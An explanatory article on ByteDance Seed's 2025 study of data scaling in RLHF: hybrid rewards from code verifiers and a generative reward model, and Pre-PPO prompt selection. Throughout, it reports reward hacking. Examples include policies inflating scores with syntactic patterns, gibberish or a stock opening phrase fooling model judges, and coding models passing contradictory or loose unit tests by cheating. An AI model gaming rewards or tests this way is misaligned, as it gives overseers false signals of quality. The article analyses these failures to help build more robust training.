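# ByteDance Seed's hybrid reward system for resisting reward hacking in RLHF

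## What problem was ByteDance Seed trying to solve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained on a large set of prompts, with the second model's predictions as its reward. Because that reward is only an estimate of what people want, the language model can learn to give answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

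In spring 2025, a team at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company that created TikTok, published a way of working around the weakness. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu et al., 2025) describes a hybrid reward system in which programs check the correctness of some answers and a language model compares other answers with a reference. The team also added a method for choosing and ordering the training prompts.

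Shen and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 28 March 2025 and revised it twice within a week. It later appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a large annual machine-learning conference. The conference record has the same abstract as the April preprint but lists seven authors instead of eight, omitting Zheng Wu, who was one of three corresponding authors in April. The experimental figures below come from the April preprint.

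### How RLHF works

The standard RLHF method has three steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Pretraining teaches a model to continue text from the internet, so it may follow a question with more questions or with stray text from a web page. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for the later steps.

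Next comes the reward model. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers give 36 of them). From these pairs a second network learns to read a prompt and an answer and to put out a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the human choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952:

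P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if people chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the gap between the scores matters.

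A Bradley-Terry (BT) reward model summarizes noisy human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Their reward models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time for contractors whose choices were not used in training.

The third step is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. PPO then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. This step needs prompts but no human-written answers, so a developer can add millions of prompts at little cost.

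Two brakes keep the policy from changing too much. One is part of PPO and limits each single update. The algorithm tracks the ratio between the new and the old probability of what the model wrote, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipping rule that removes any incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, an update gains nothing by making a good choice more than 1.2 times as likely as before. Many small updates can still add up to a long journey, however, so Ouyang and colleagues also charged the policy for its total distance from the SFT model. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in pretraining text, the quantity they maximised was

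r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and β the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the SFT model loses 0.23 points of reward. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

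RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, places it between supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which automatic correctness checks provide the reward. The ByteDance system combines preference rewards and correctness checks in a single training run.

### Reward hacking

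Shen and colleagues define reward hacking as exploiting flaws in the reward function to raise the reward without achieving the intended objective. They trace the flaws in reward models to three sources: a formula that does not match how people's preferences work, wrong or ambiguous labels in the comparison data, and poor generalisation to answers unlike those in the training data. Poor generalisation is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps changing and so keeps producing kinds of answers that the reward model was not trained on.

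The classic measurement came from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The score from the stand-in judge rose at first and later fell, even as the score under optimisation went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the judge's score under reinforcement learning as

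R(d) = d (a − b log d)

with a and b depending on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and training past that point makes the answers worse. The KL penalty did not rescue the policy in their experiments. It worked like stopping early: the policy halted sooner on the same curve and did not reach a better one, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

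How far a policy can safely be optimized depends on how accurate the reward model is. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula also closely fit their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because the gain depends on the logarithm of M, ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the useful K. New prompts for the PPO step add nothing to it, because they are not comparisons and do not change the reward model's accuracy.

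The problem also affects released products. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything a user told it, and withdrew the update three days later. One reward signal had overpowered the main ones. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics, and that trial users preferred the new model while expert testers said it "felt off".

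### The first run

The ByteDance team began with a plain question of scale: would more prompts make RLHF work better? They had one million, from public sources and human annotators, covering mathematics, coding, instruction-following, creative writing and logical reasoning. They collected five million more, mostly from open sources and in much the same fields, and trained on all six million together. (A figure caption in the paper gives six million for the new prompts alone; the main text gives five.)

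The result was no gain at all. On the team's own test set, TestSet V1.0, the run scored 37.7 overall. The baseline, a model of about 25 billion parameters that had trained with PPO on the original million, also scored 37.7. The breakdown by skill, from Shen and colleagues, has a little more in it:

| Skill | Original 1 million prompts | All 6 million prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 26.4 | 27.1 | +0.7 |
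| Instruction-following | 35.1 | 34.8 | −0.3 |
| STEM | 48.8 | 49.3 | +0.5 |
| Coding | 50.9 | 51.6 | +0.7 |
| Language processing | 24.8 | 24.7 | −0.1 |
| Knowledge | 36.1 | 37.0 | +0.9 |
| Contextual understanding | 40.6 | 40.0 | −0.6 |
| Out-of-distribution prompts | 40.5 | 39.0 | −1.5 |
| Overall | 37.7 | 37.7 | 0.0 |

The small gains are in subjects where questions tend to have definite answers, and the largest loss is on prompts unlike the training data. These are single runs and most of the changes are under a point, so the pattern is suggestive at best, though it fits what the team concluded next.

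Overall performance climbed until about step 3,500 of training and then slowly declined, as Gao and colleagues had found with their artificial judge. Shen and colleagues saw this pattern in creative tasks and instruction-following, and they attribute it to the policy learning "certain syntactic patterns" that inflated the reward. Their account of mathematics is inconsistent. They list it in one passage among the skills that improved and then deteriorated, but report in another that both mathematics and coding improved steadily throughout the same run. The second account matters more for their argument because they went on to prioritize mathematics and coding early in training, on the ground that the rewards for these subjects were harder to hack.

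To find out why five million prompts had added nothing, the team looked at the reward scores on the new prompts. Most came from a generative reward model (GenRM), here a language model that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was the ground truth, a known correct answer. For everything else, it was a best-of-N answer, the one the BT reward model scored highest among N answers sampled from the SFT model.

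About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, both with the small model and with a larger one of about 150 billion parameters. If the scores were right, the policy was beating the reference nine times in ten, which is suspiciously high. On a mathematics problem, an answer can hardly be much better than a correct reference. With best-of-N references, if N were five and the policy were no better than the SFT model, it would beat the reference only one time in six, so either training had improved the policy enormously or the scores were wrong.

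When the team read the answers, they found that many high-scoring ones showed reward hacking and were worse than the references they had supposedly beaten. Hacking became more frequent and more severe as the reward rose. This is worse than random noise, which would tend to average out over millions of prompts. PPO reinforces whatever scores highest, so it was pushing the model hardest towards the answers with the worst hacking.

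This diagnosis rests on manual inspection, and Shen and colleagues say only that "a substantial portion" of the answers were hacked, so it is unclear how many of the 90% were real improvements. The rest of their work builds on the direction of the error. Pre-PPO, their method of selecting prompts, treats a high score on a new prompt as a warning sign and a low score as a reason to keep the prompt.

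### Shrinking variety

The team identified two bottlenecks, reward hacking and a steady fall in response entropy, which measures how varied the policy's answers are. A model that chooses evenly between two answers has an entropy of one bit; if it chooses one of them 99% of the time, the entropy drops to about 0.08 bits. Some narrowing is intended, since training is meant to make bad answers rare. But PPO learns from differences in reward between the answers it samples, so it can learn little once they are nearly alike. Shen and colleagues add that low variety hurts creative work and may make the model less adaptable to new kinds of task.

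A developer can fight reward hacking with iterated RLHF, which means collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's answers, retraining the reward model and starting another round. Shen and colleagues accept that this helps, but it does not restore the variety that the policy's answers have lost. They came to see that loss as a critical limit on how far RLHF can scale.

They also estimate that RLHF performed only about as well as drawing five answers from the SFT model and keeping the one that the reward model ranked highest. That is a small gain for a full training run with millions of prompts, because the selection method involves no reinforcement learning and optimises only very gently. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, log n − (n − 1)/n, the best of five answers lies only about 0.8 units of KL divergence from the SFT model. RLHF still has a practical advantage, because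 the finished model needs to write one answer instead of five.

Shen and colleagues concluded that reward hacking and falling response variety were both "stubbornly resistant to complete resolution". They tried to get as much learning as possible out of each run before these problems undermined it, instead of continuing to look for a reward that no policy could hack.

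## How does the system score an answer, and which scores resist hacking longest?

Shen and colleagues' reward system is hybrid because it uses different scorers for different kinds of tasks, rather than blending several scores for one answer. Programs called reasoning task verifiers (RTVs) check code. The GenRM scores all other answers, comparing them with a correct answer in mathematics and logic and with a best-of-N answer in open-ended tasks. The BT reward model is therefore used only to pick the best-of-N answers.

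When a coding prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list, for example, the policy writes the function and a sandbox (an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage) runs it on prepared inputs. The reward depends on whether the outputs match the expected ones. A function that takes the middle element without first sorting the list fails, even if its comments are tidy.

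A mathematics prompt might be "How many divisors does 360 have?" The dataset includes the correct answer, 24, and the GenRM compares the policy's solution with that answer. A solution ending in 24 should score about 0.5, and one ending in 20 should score close to 0.

A prompt for a short story about a lighthouse has no correct answer to look up, so the SFT model writes N stories, the BT model scores them, and the top story becomes the reference. During training, the GenRM compares each new story from the policy with that reference. If the policy's stories beat the reference more and more often, the policy may have learned to write better or to fool the GenRM, and the score alone doesn't show which.

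### How the GenRM compares two answers

Shen and colleagues describe the GenRM only in outline. The closest published specification is in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the same month and shares three authors with their paper. It describes a pairwise reward model in full, though the two teams' models may differ in detail. The papers also use "ground truth" differently. Xu and colleagues apply the term to a best-of-N answer, while Shen and colleagues describe using such an answer as working without ground truth.

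The model receives a prompt, two answers and a yes-or-no question about whether one answer is better than the other. It responds without reasoning first. The reward comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no", so a less probable "yes" gives a lower reward. Xu and colleagues trained the model on 261,760 comparisons labelled by people.

Language models tend to favour an answer because of where it stands in the text. To counter this, the team showed the model every training pair in both orders and added a small penalty for verdicts that changed with the order. They also ask the question twice whenever they compute a reward:

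r = ½ [ p(yes | y, y*) + p(no | y*, y) ]

Here y is the new answer, y* is the reference, and each question asks whether the answer named first is better. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 when asked about the new answer and "no" a probability of 0.70 when asked about the reference, the reward is the average, 0.75. Averaging also cancels a bias toward "yes". If the two answers are identical and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 both times, the reward is ½ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5.

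The pairwise model was modestly more accurate than a BT-style model, which scores one answer at a time. On an internal Chinese test set, the pairwise model agreed with the human label 69.5% of the time and the BT-style model 65.8%, so even the better model made many errors that a policy could exploit. On prompts unlike the training data, agreement was 74.4% and 70.9%, and on the public RewardBench test the two models scored about the same. Having the pairwise model judge each pair in both orders added roughly one point on the internal set, but on the unfamiliar prompts it did no better than the more accurate of the two orders alone.

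PPO also needs a value model, a separate network that predicts the reward each answer is measured against. Because the reward now depends on a reference that the policy is never given, Xu and colleagues tested giving that reference to the value model. On a small model, this raised the reasoning score from 36.8 to 39.5 and the coding score from 15.8 to 18.9.

With these parts in place, Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model twice, once with standard PPO and once with the pairwise version. The pairwise version scored 52.3 overall on their internal tests, compared with 50.9 for standard PPO. It gained 3.0 points on language processing and 2.5 on long-text tasks but lost 0.4 on STEM. Results on public benchmarks were also mixed. The score rose from 50.2 to 54.2 on KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules, but fell from 47.4 to 45.9 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.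 Xu and colleagues credit the reasoning gains to less reward hacking, but they report no measurement of hacking in either run.

### Does a ceiling on the reward help?

Xu and colleagues argue that hacking should decrease because of the shape of the reward. A BT score has no upper limit, so the policy can keep raising it by exaggerating a feature that the reward model overrates. The pairwise reward is a probability, roughly the sigmoid of the gap between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". Widening that gap from 0 to 1 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, while widening it from 4 to 5 raises the reward from 0.982 to 0.993, about a twentieth as much. Once an answer clearly beats the reference, the policy gains little by improving its score further, and learning shifts to prompts where the two answers are close. They also derive an upper limit on how far one update can move the policy,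 which is lower when rewards are closer to the value model's predictions.

They were confident enough to set the KL penalty at only 0.001, and they report that the policy could move far from its starting point without hacking the reward. This is hard to reconcile with Shen and colleagues' first run, where rewards also lay between 0 and 1 but the worst hacking came with the highest scores.

One possible reason is the sigmoid's slope, which is p(1 − p) at a reward of p. The slope is 0.25 at parity (p = 0.5) and still 0.16 at a reward of 0.8, so a trick can lift an answer from 0.5 to 0.8 well before the curve flattens. A ceiling limits the size of a mistaken reward, but the policy still gets a higher reward by triggering the mistake than by avoiding it.

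A more direct test supports the same conclusion. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took a BT model's score for the new answer, subtracted its score for a reference answer, and passed the difference through a sigmoid. They trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with and without this step. After one pass through the data, the model trained with ordinary PPO won only 0.1% of length-corrected comparisons with the SFT model, as judged by another language model. The model trained with the sigmoid won 70.8%. The sigmoid had only a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run, but it gave developers a longer period in which they could stop training and still have a good model, which was its main benefit.

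### The choice of reference

The BT model has no direct say in the GenRM's verdict, but its errors can enter through the references it picks. Xu and colleagues tested this on a small model by changing how many SFT answers the BT-style model had to choose from:

| Reference answer | Coding score after training | Overall score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 16.6 | 40.1 |
| A single sample (N = 1) | 18.6 | 39.2 |
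| Best of 5 | 16.6 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 16.7 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 17.3 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 16.1 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 16.7 | 41.2 |

Better references helped up to N = 30. Xu and colleagues think that beyond that point, the BT-style model increasingly gives the top score to an answer it overrates. This would be the same effect that Gao and colleagues measured, occurring here without any training of the policy. But the drop from 41.7 to 41.2 is small enough to be noise, so the exact peak means little.

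The worst of five answers made a better reference than a single random one, which the team attributes to consistency. A random answer may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so a reward of 0.7 means something different each time, whereas the worst of five is reliably weak. Coding was the exception, with its best result from a single answer (N = 1). That is one column of one experiment, but it gives no reason to let a preference model choose the reference answer for code when unit tests are available.

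### Which tasks kept improving

Shen and colleagues compared the scorers by tracking test scores during training. Scores on tasks with RTV rewards improved throughout. Scores on tasks where the GenRM had a ground-truth answer improved until about step 2,800. Scores on tasks rewarded by a BT model, or by the GenRM with a best-of-N reference, rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. The team therefore ranks RTV as the most resistant to hacking, followed by the GenRM with ground truth and then the GenRM without it, and the NeurIPS abstract gives the same order.

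The ranking is plausible, but these curves are weak evidence for it. They compare coding with mathematics and creative writing, whereas a fair test would use different scorers on the same prompts. Coding may have kept improving because the model had more left to learn there. Shen and colleagues also did not count hacked answers during training, and they mention overfitting as another possible cause of the late decline. The comparison comes from the smaller model only.

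The BT model and the GenRM on best-of-N references are grouped under a single figure of 2,100 steps, so it is also unclear whether the GenRM, which replaced the BT model as the scorer for open-ended tasks, lasted any longer. The 70-billion-parameter comparison by Xu and colleagues is better evidence that the switch helps, although it measures final quality rather than resistance to hacking.

The team also measured how finely each scorer distinguishes between answers. They sampled five answers to each prompt and computed the largest edit distance between any two, which is the number of small insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They then sorted the prompts into ten groups by this distance and measured how much the reward varied within each group. When the answers were nearly identical, RTV gave the largest score differences, followed by the GenRM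 with ground truth. The GenRM without ground truth gave no meaningful differences for these answers, and its scores varied more only as the texts became more different.

If small changes barely affect the reward, PPO learns mostly from large ones, such as a new format or a much longer answer. But how much a small change should affect the reward depends on the task. Changing 24 to 25 makes a solution wrong, while changing one word of a story usually leaves it about as good as before, so similar scores for similar stories may be correct.

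### The same mathematics under different scorers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison missing from the ByteDance curves. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same set of mathematics problems with different verifiers, all of which had the correct answers. The model averaged 55.0 on six benchmarks when trained with hand-written matching rules alone, and 57.3 when a small off-the-shelf language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected.

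The team then fine-tuned that small model to be a better verifier. Its accuracy on a fixed test improved, but the policy learned to exploit it during training. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while correctness, as judged independently by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had begun to answer with single symbols or long strings of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

This did not happen in training with the rules or the untuned model. Nor did it happen with a fine-tuned verifier that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, whose reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. This is encouraging for ByteDance if its GenRM works like the one Xu and colleagues describe, which answers yes or no straight away.

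However, a verifier can be flawed even if a training run shows no reward hacking. When Huang and colleagues gave nonsense answers directly to the untuned verifier, it often accepted them, so the policy had probably been too weak to find the flaw.

Larger judges fail too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed even though its 72-billion-parameter judge had the correct answers. The policy came to write only a stock opening phrase, which the judge kept marking correct. Many models had this weakness, but adding 20,000 such openings, labelled as wrong, to a verifier's training data removed most of it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which a policy also learned to fool a judge that had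 the correct answers to school mathematics problems. Under rule-based rewards the problem was milder, with the policy focusing too much on the required format.

So programs do seem harder to game than language models on the same kind of task, as Shen and colleagues claim, but they also reject some correct answers. The rules that Huang and colleagues tested were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they missed 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on a hard dataset. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most where answers are difficult to check. Sending mathematics to a GenRM with the correct answer is reasonable because it misses fewer correct solutions, though it increases exposure to hacking.

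### How far unit tests can be gamed

RTV comes first in the ByteDance ranking, and unit tests are its main example. How well they resist hacking depends on what the policy can see and change. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks when working as an agent inside a real software project, but only 2.9% when writing a single function. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also reduced honest performance.

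An RLHF prompt that asks for one piece of code resembles the easier case, provided the policy cannot access the tests. Agents have more ways to cheat, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines how they can recover the reference solution from the project files even when the tests are hidden.

Tests can also be too loose, so wrong code passes without any tampering. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write incorrect fixes for 49 real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing fix that behaved differently from the correct one on 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, with the same tests and instructions. Resistance to hacking therefore depends on both the scorer and the policy, and the steady progress of a 25-billion-parameter model in early 2025 is weak evidence of what a stronger model would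 do with the same tests.

Rajan also checked 873 solutions that had been included in a real training set because they passed their tests, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. Rewarding bad solutions can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), one coding model's rate of exploiting tests on a separate benchmark rose from 4% to 41% after training in an environment that allowed cheating.

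### Larger judges for open-ended tasks

No program can check whether a story is good, so the weakest part of the ByteDance system depends on how good a GenRM can become. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained GenRMs with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing and used them to train policies. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge rated the results. Larger GenRMs produced higher-rated policies, even when the GenRM was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, moving from a 4-billion to a 14-billion-parameter GenRM raised the peak Elo rating from 1,488 to 1,719.

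A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the reference judge on a fixed test, but judges that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The reasoning judges' policies also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points against 60. The few points of accuracy that separate the pairwise model of Xu and colleagues from a BT-style one therefore do not establish that the pairwise model is harder to hack.

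The advantage of answering at once is uncertain, because the reference judge also answered at once and came from the same model family. A different judge used by Raychev and colleagues rated the stories from answer-only training higher in only 42 of 80 comparisons. High ratings also did not guarantee variety. In one answer-only run, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint began with the same line.

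## How were the training prompts chosen and ordered, and what did that gain?

Even with the new scorers, the reward for open-ended tasks was still easy to hack. Shen and colleagues therefore added only a small selection of the five million new prompts and began training with the tasks that had the most reliable rewards.

### Selecting prompts with low scores

Despite its name, Pre-PPO starts with a full PPO run:

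1. Train the policy with PPO on all the prompts, old and new.
2. Score its answers to the new prompts with the GenRM.
3. Normalize the scores within each domain, such as mathematics or creative writing.
4. Keep the 10% of new prompts with the lowest normalized scores.
5. Add them to the original million prompts and train again.

With five million new prompts, step 4 keeps about 500,000, so the final set has about 1.5 million.

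Normalization matters because the same score means different things in different domains. Suppose mathematics prompts average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and story prompts average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05. (These numbers are invented, and the paper does not give its formula.) A mathematics prompt that scores 0.50 is only a third of a standard deviation below its domain's average, while a story prompt that scores 0.75 is two standard deviations below and among the lowest in its domain. Normalized scores would select the story prompt first, whereas raw scores would select the mathematics prompt first and leave few stories in the final 10%.

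The team selected the prompts with the 25-billion-parameter model and reused the selection for the 150-billion-parameter one to save computing.

### Code first, then mathematics

The new training order starts with coding prompts alone, gradually adds mathematics and ends with the full mix of tasks. It follows the team's ranking of the scorers by resistance to hacking. Delaying the open-ended tasks, whose scores had peaked earliest, should bring the peaks closer together, so that one checkpoint can score near the peak on every task.

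Starting with code can also mean training on more code. Shen and colleagues say they increased the number of prompts for tasks with verifiers, but also that the final method used roughly as many mathematics and coding prompts as the first run. Their experiments therefore don't cleanly separate the effect of the order from that of the amount.

### Test scores

The baseline was PPO on the original million prompts. The team tested a checkpoint every 100 steps on TestSet V1.0, up to step 4,000, and kept the best one from each run. It then compared these checkpoints on TestSet V2.0, which shares some prompts with V1.0 but adds harder ones.

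| Model | Test set | PPO on original prompts | Pre-PPO and new order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion parameters | V1.0 | 37.7 | 38.8 | +1.1 |
| 25 billion parameters | V2.0 | 23.9 | 25.1 | +1.2 |
| 150 billion parameters | V1.0 | 49.7 | 50.8 | +1.1 |
| 150 billion parameters | V2.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 | +1.4 |

The gains are consistent but small. The larger baseline model beats the smaller one by 12.0 points on V1.0, so the new method improves the score by about a tenth as much as using a model six times the size. Choosing the best of 40 checkpoints on V1.0 inflates both runs' scores on that set. V2.0 is a better guide, although the overlap means it is not fully independent. Both test sets are internal to ByteDance, so outsiders cannot compare the scores with those of other models.

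The gains were larger on V2.0 than on the other set, but only by 0.1 points for the small model and 0.3 for the large one. That difference is too small to support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that the method generalizes well to harder prompts.

On V2.0, the large model improved most in STEM (+3.9), language processing (+2.8) and coding (+2.2), while knowledge and contextual understanding fell by 0.1 and 0.2. But results for single skills are unstable. On V1.0, the same model lost 0.8 points in language processing. One of the clearer improvements was on prompts unlike the training data, where scores had fallen most in the first run. On V1.0, the new method raised the small model's score on these prompts from 40.5 to 43.6.

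These experiments measure the effect of choosing and ordering prompts. Shen and colleagues report no run with the same prompts in the same order and only a BT reward model, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the hybrid reward.

### Human evaluation

The team also had people grade the large model's answers to newly introduced test prompts:

| Skill | PPO on original prompts | Pre-PPO and new order | Change | p-value |
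|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.3 | 66.1 | +2.8 | 0.41 |
| STEM | 76.7 | 80.6 | +3.9 | 0.04 |
| Instruction-following | 46.7 | 48.3 | +1.6 | 0.39 |
| Creative tasks | 52.1 | 54.6 | +2.5 | 0.09 |
| Coding | 67.2 | 71.0 | +3.8 | 0.12 |
| Overall | 64.4 | 67.6 | +3.2 | 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. The overall result is fairly strong evidence of an improvement, and it matters more than the automatic scores because human graders don't share the GenRM's weaknesses. The evidence for individual skills is much weaker, because only STEM falls below the usual 0.05 threshold, and five independent tests of equally good models would produce at least one p-value of 0.04 or lower about 18% of the time.

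Annotators noticed better reasoning and richer content than with the baseline, but also more code-rendering faults. One published example is a genetics problem about fruit flies with a checkable answer. Only the long-winged offspring breed, but the baseline model included short-winged flies in its calculation and got a ratio of 2:2:3:3. The new model left them out and correctly gave 4:2:6:3.

The writing example, which Shen and colleagues present as a case of careful instruction-following, is less convincing. The prompt asked for a title that included the amounts of money involved, but the new model's title has none, even though its article mentions spending of 20 billion yuan.

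### Which change helped more

On the large model, most of the gain came from Pre-PPO. The table gives V2.0 scores, and the changes are calculated from those scores because several of the differences in the paper are wrong. For example, the paper lists a gain of 1.1 in knowledge, but the score rose from 45.6 to 45.7.

| Skill | Baseline | Pre-PPO alone | Pre-PPO and new order | Change from Pre-PPO | Further change from order |
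|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 29.5 | 31.3 | 31.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| Instruction-following | 36.3 | 35.9 | 36.4 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| STEM | 28.0 | 30.8 | 31.9 | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| Coding | 48.5 | 49.5 | 50.7 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Language processing | 29.5 | 32.3 | 32.3 | +2.8 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Contextual understanding | 36.8 | 36.1 | 36.6 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
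| Out-of-distribution prompts | 35.0 | 37.9 | 37.1 | +2.9 | −0.8 |
| Overall | 34.0 | 35.1 | 35.4 | +1.1 | +0.3 |

The new order helped mainly in STEM and coding, the subjects it prioritises. On the small model, the coding score passed the baseline's plateau within 1,000 steps. This early lead is unsurprising because the run began with only coding prompts.

Pre-PPO alone made no difference to the small model for the first 2,000 steps. After that, the baseline levelled off while the Pre-PPO run kept improving until about step 4,000. Shen and colleagues conclude that the selected prompts are harder to hack, which fits the timing. But the run could also have kept improving because half a million new prompts gave the policy more to learn from.

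Overall performance dropped noticeably when the team kept the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%, and the team concluded that good training prompts are scarce. The drop may also have come from diluting the original million prompts, which included prompts from human annotators. They make up about two-thirds of the training set when the team keeps 10% of the new prompts, but only half at 20% and 29% at 50%. The paper reports no run with a random 10% of the new prompts, which would have shown how much the low scores mattered.

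### Fine distinctions before coarse ones

Shen and colleagues also attribute the gains to the order in which a policy learns. They argue that coarse differences between answers, such as a new format, are easy to learn, but a policy that learns them first quickly loses variety and then struggles with fine distinctions, such as a single wrong step in a calculation. In their view, mathematics and coding should come early because they are full of fine distinctions.

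The team examined Pre-PPO's choices by again using edit distance, this time comparing it with the GenRM's scores. Prompts with very different answers tended to score higher in creative writing and role-play, while prompts with similar answers tended to score higher in mathematics and logic. Because Pre-PPO kept only low-scoring prompts, it discarded creative prompts with coarse differences, as the theory recommends, but also mathematics and logic prompts with fine differences, which the theory treats as especially valuable. Putting those prompts back improved overall performance slightly.

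A simpler explanation is that removing high-scoring prompts removes suspect prompts from creative tasks but only easy ones from mathematics. In mathematics, the reference is a correct answer, so a high score usually means that the policy solved the problem, and similar answers suggest that it can do so reliably. A high score is more likely to be a sign of hacking in creative tasks, where the reference is a best-of-N answer.

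The team never tested the theory directly by ordering prompts by edit distance, which it considers too crude and computationally demanding a measure for training. The theory is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's o1 models, whose long chains of reasoning make any two answers differ greatly, yet the approach works. Shen and colleagues suggest the long reasoning turns fine differences into coarse ones that are easier to learn, but they acknowledge there may be a deeper explanation.

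The entropy results are mixed too. Compared with the baseline, the new method kept answers more varied in creative writing and role-play but less varied in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. Shen and colleagues think removing coarse creative prompts slowed the loss of variety. But the new order also delays creative training, and less training on a task could by itself leave the answers more varied.

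Independent evidence supports a similar order for a different reason. In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on coding, mathematics, general questions and creative writing, using a language model to judge the writing. They first trained on each task separately to measure how it affected the others, then calculated that training on code, followed by mathematics, general questions and finally writing, would cause the least forgetting.

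Training in that order produced higher average scores than mixing the tasks from the start, with 60.4 against 54.8 in mathematics and 35.4 against 32.1 in coding. Writing improved only from 83.0 to 84.2. Omni-Thinker also found that training on code and mathematics lowered entropy across all tasks, while training on writing raised it. These results support putting code and mathematics first, but they don't show that fine distinctions are the reason.

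### Hard prompts or hack-resistant ones?

Shen and colleagues describe low-scoring prompts as both harder to learn from and less prone to hacking, but a low score does not show which of these applies to a given prompt. The prompt may even be faulty. If the reference answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, a correct solution will score badly and Pre-PPO will tend to keep the problem.

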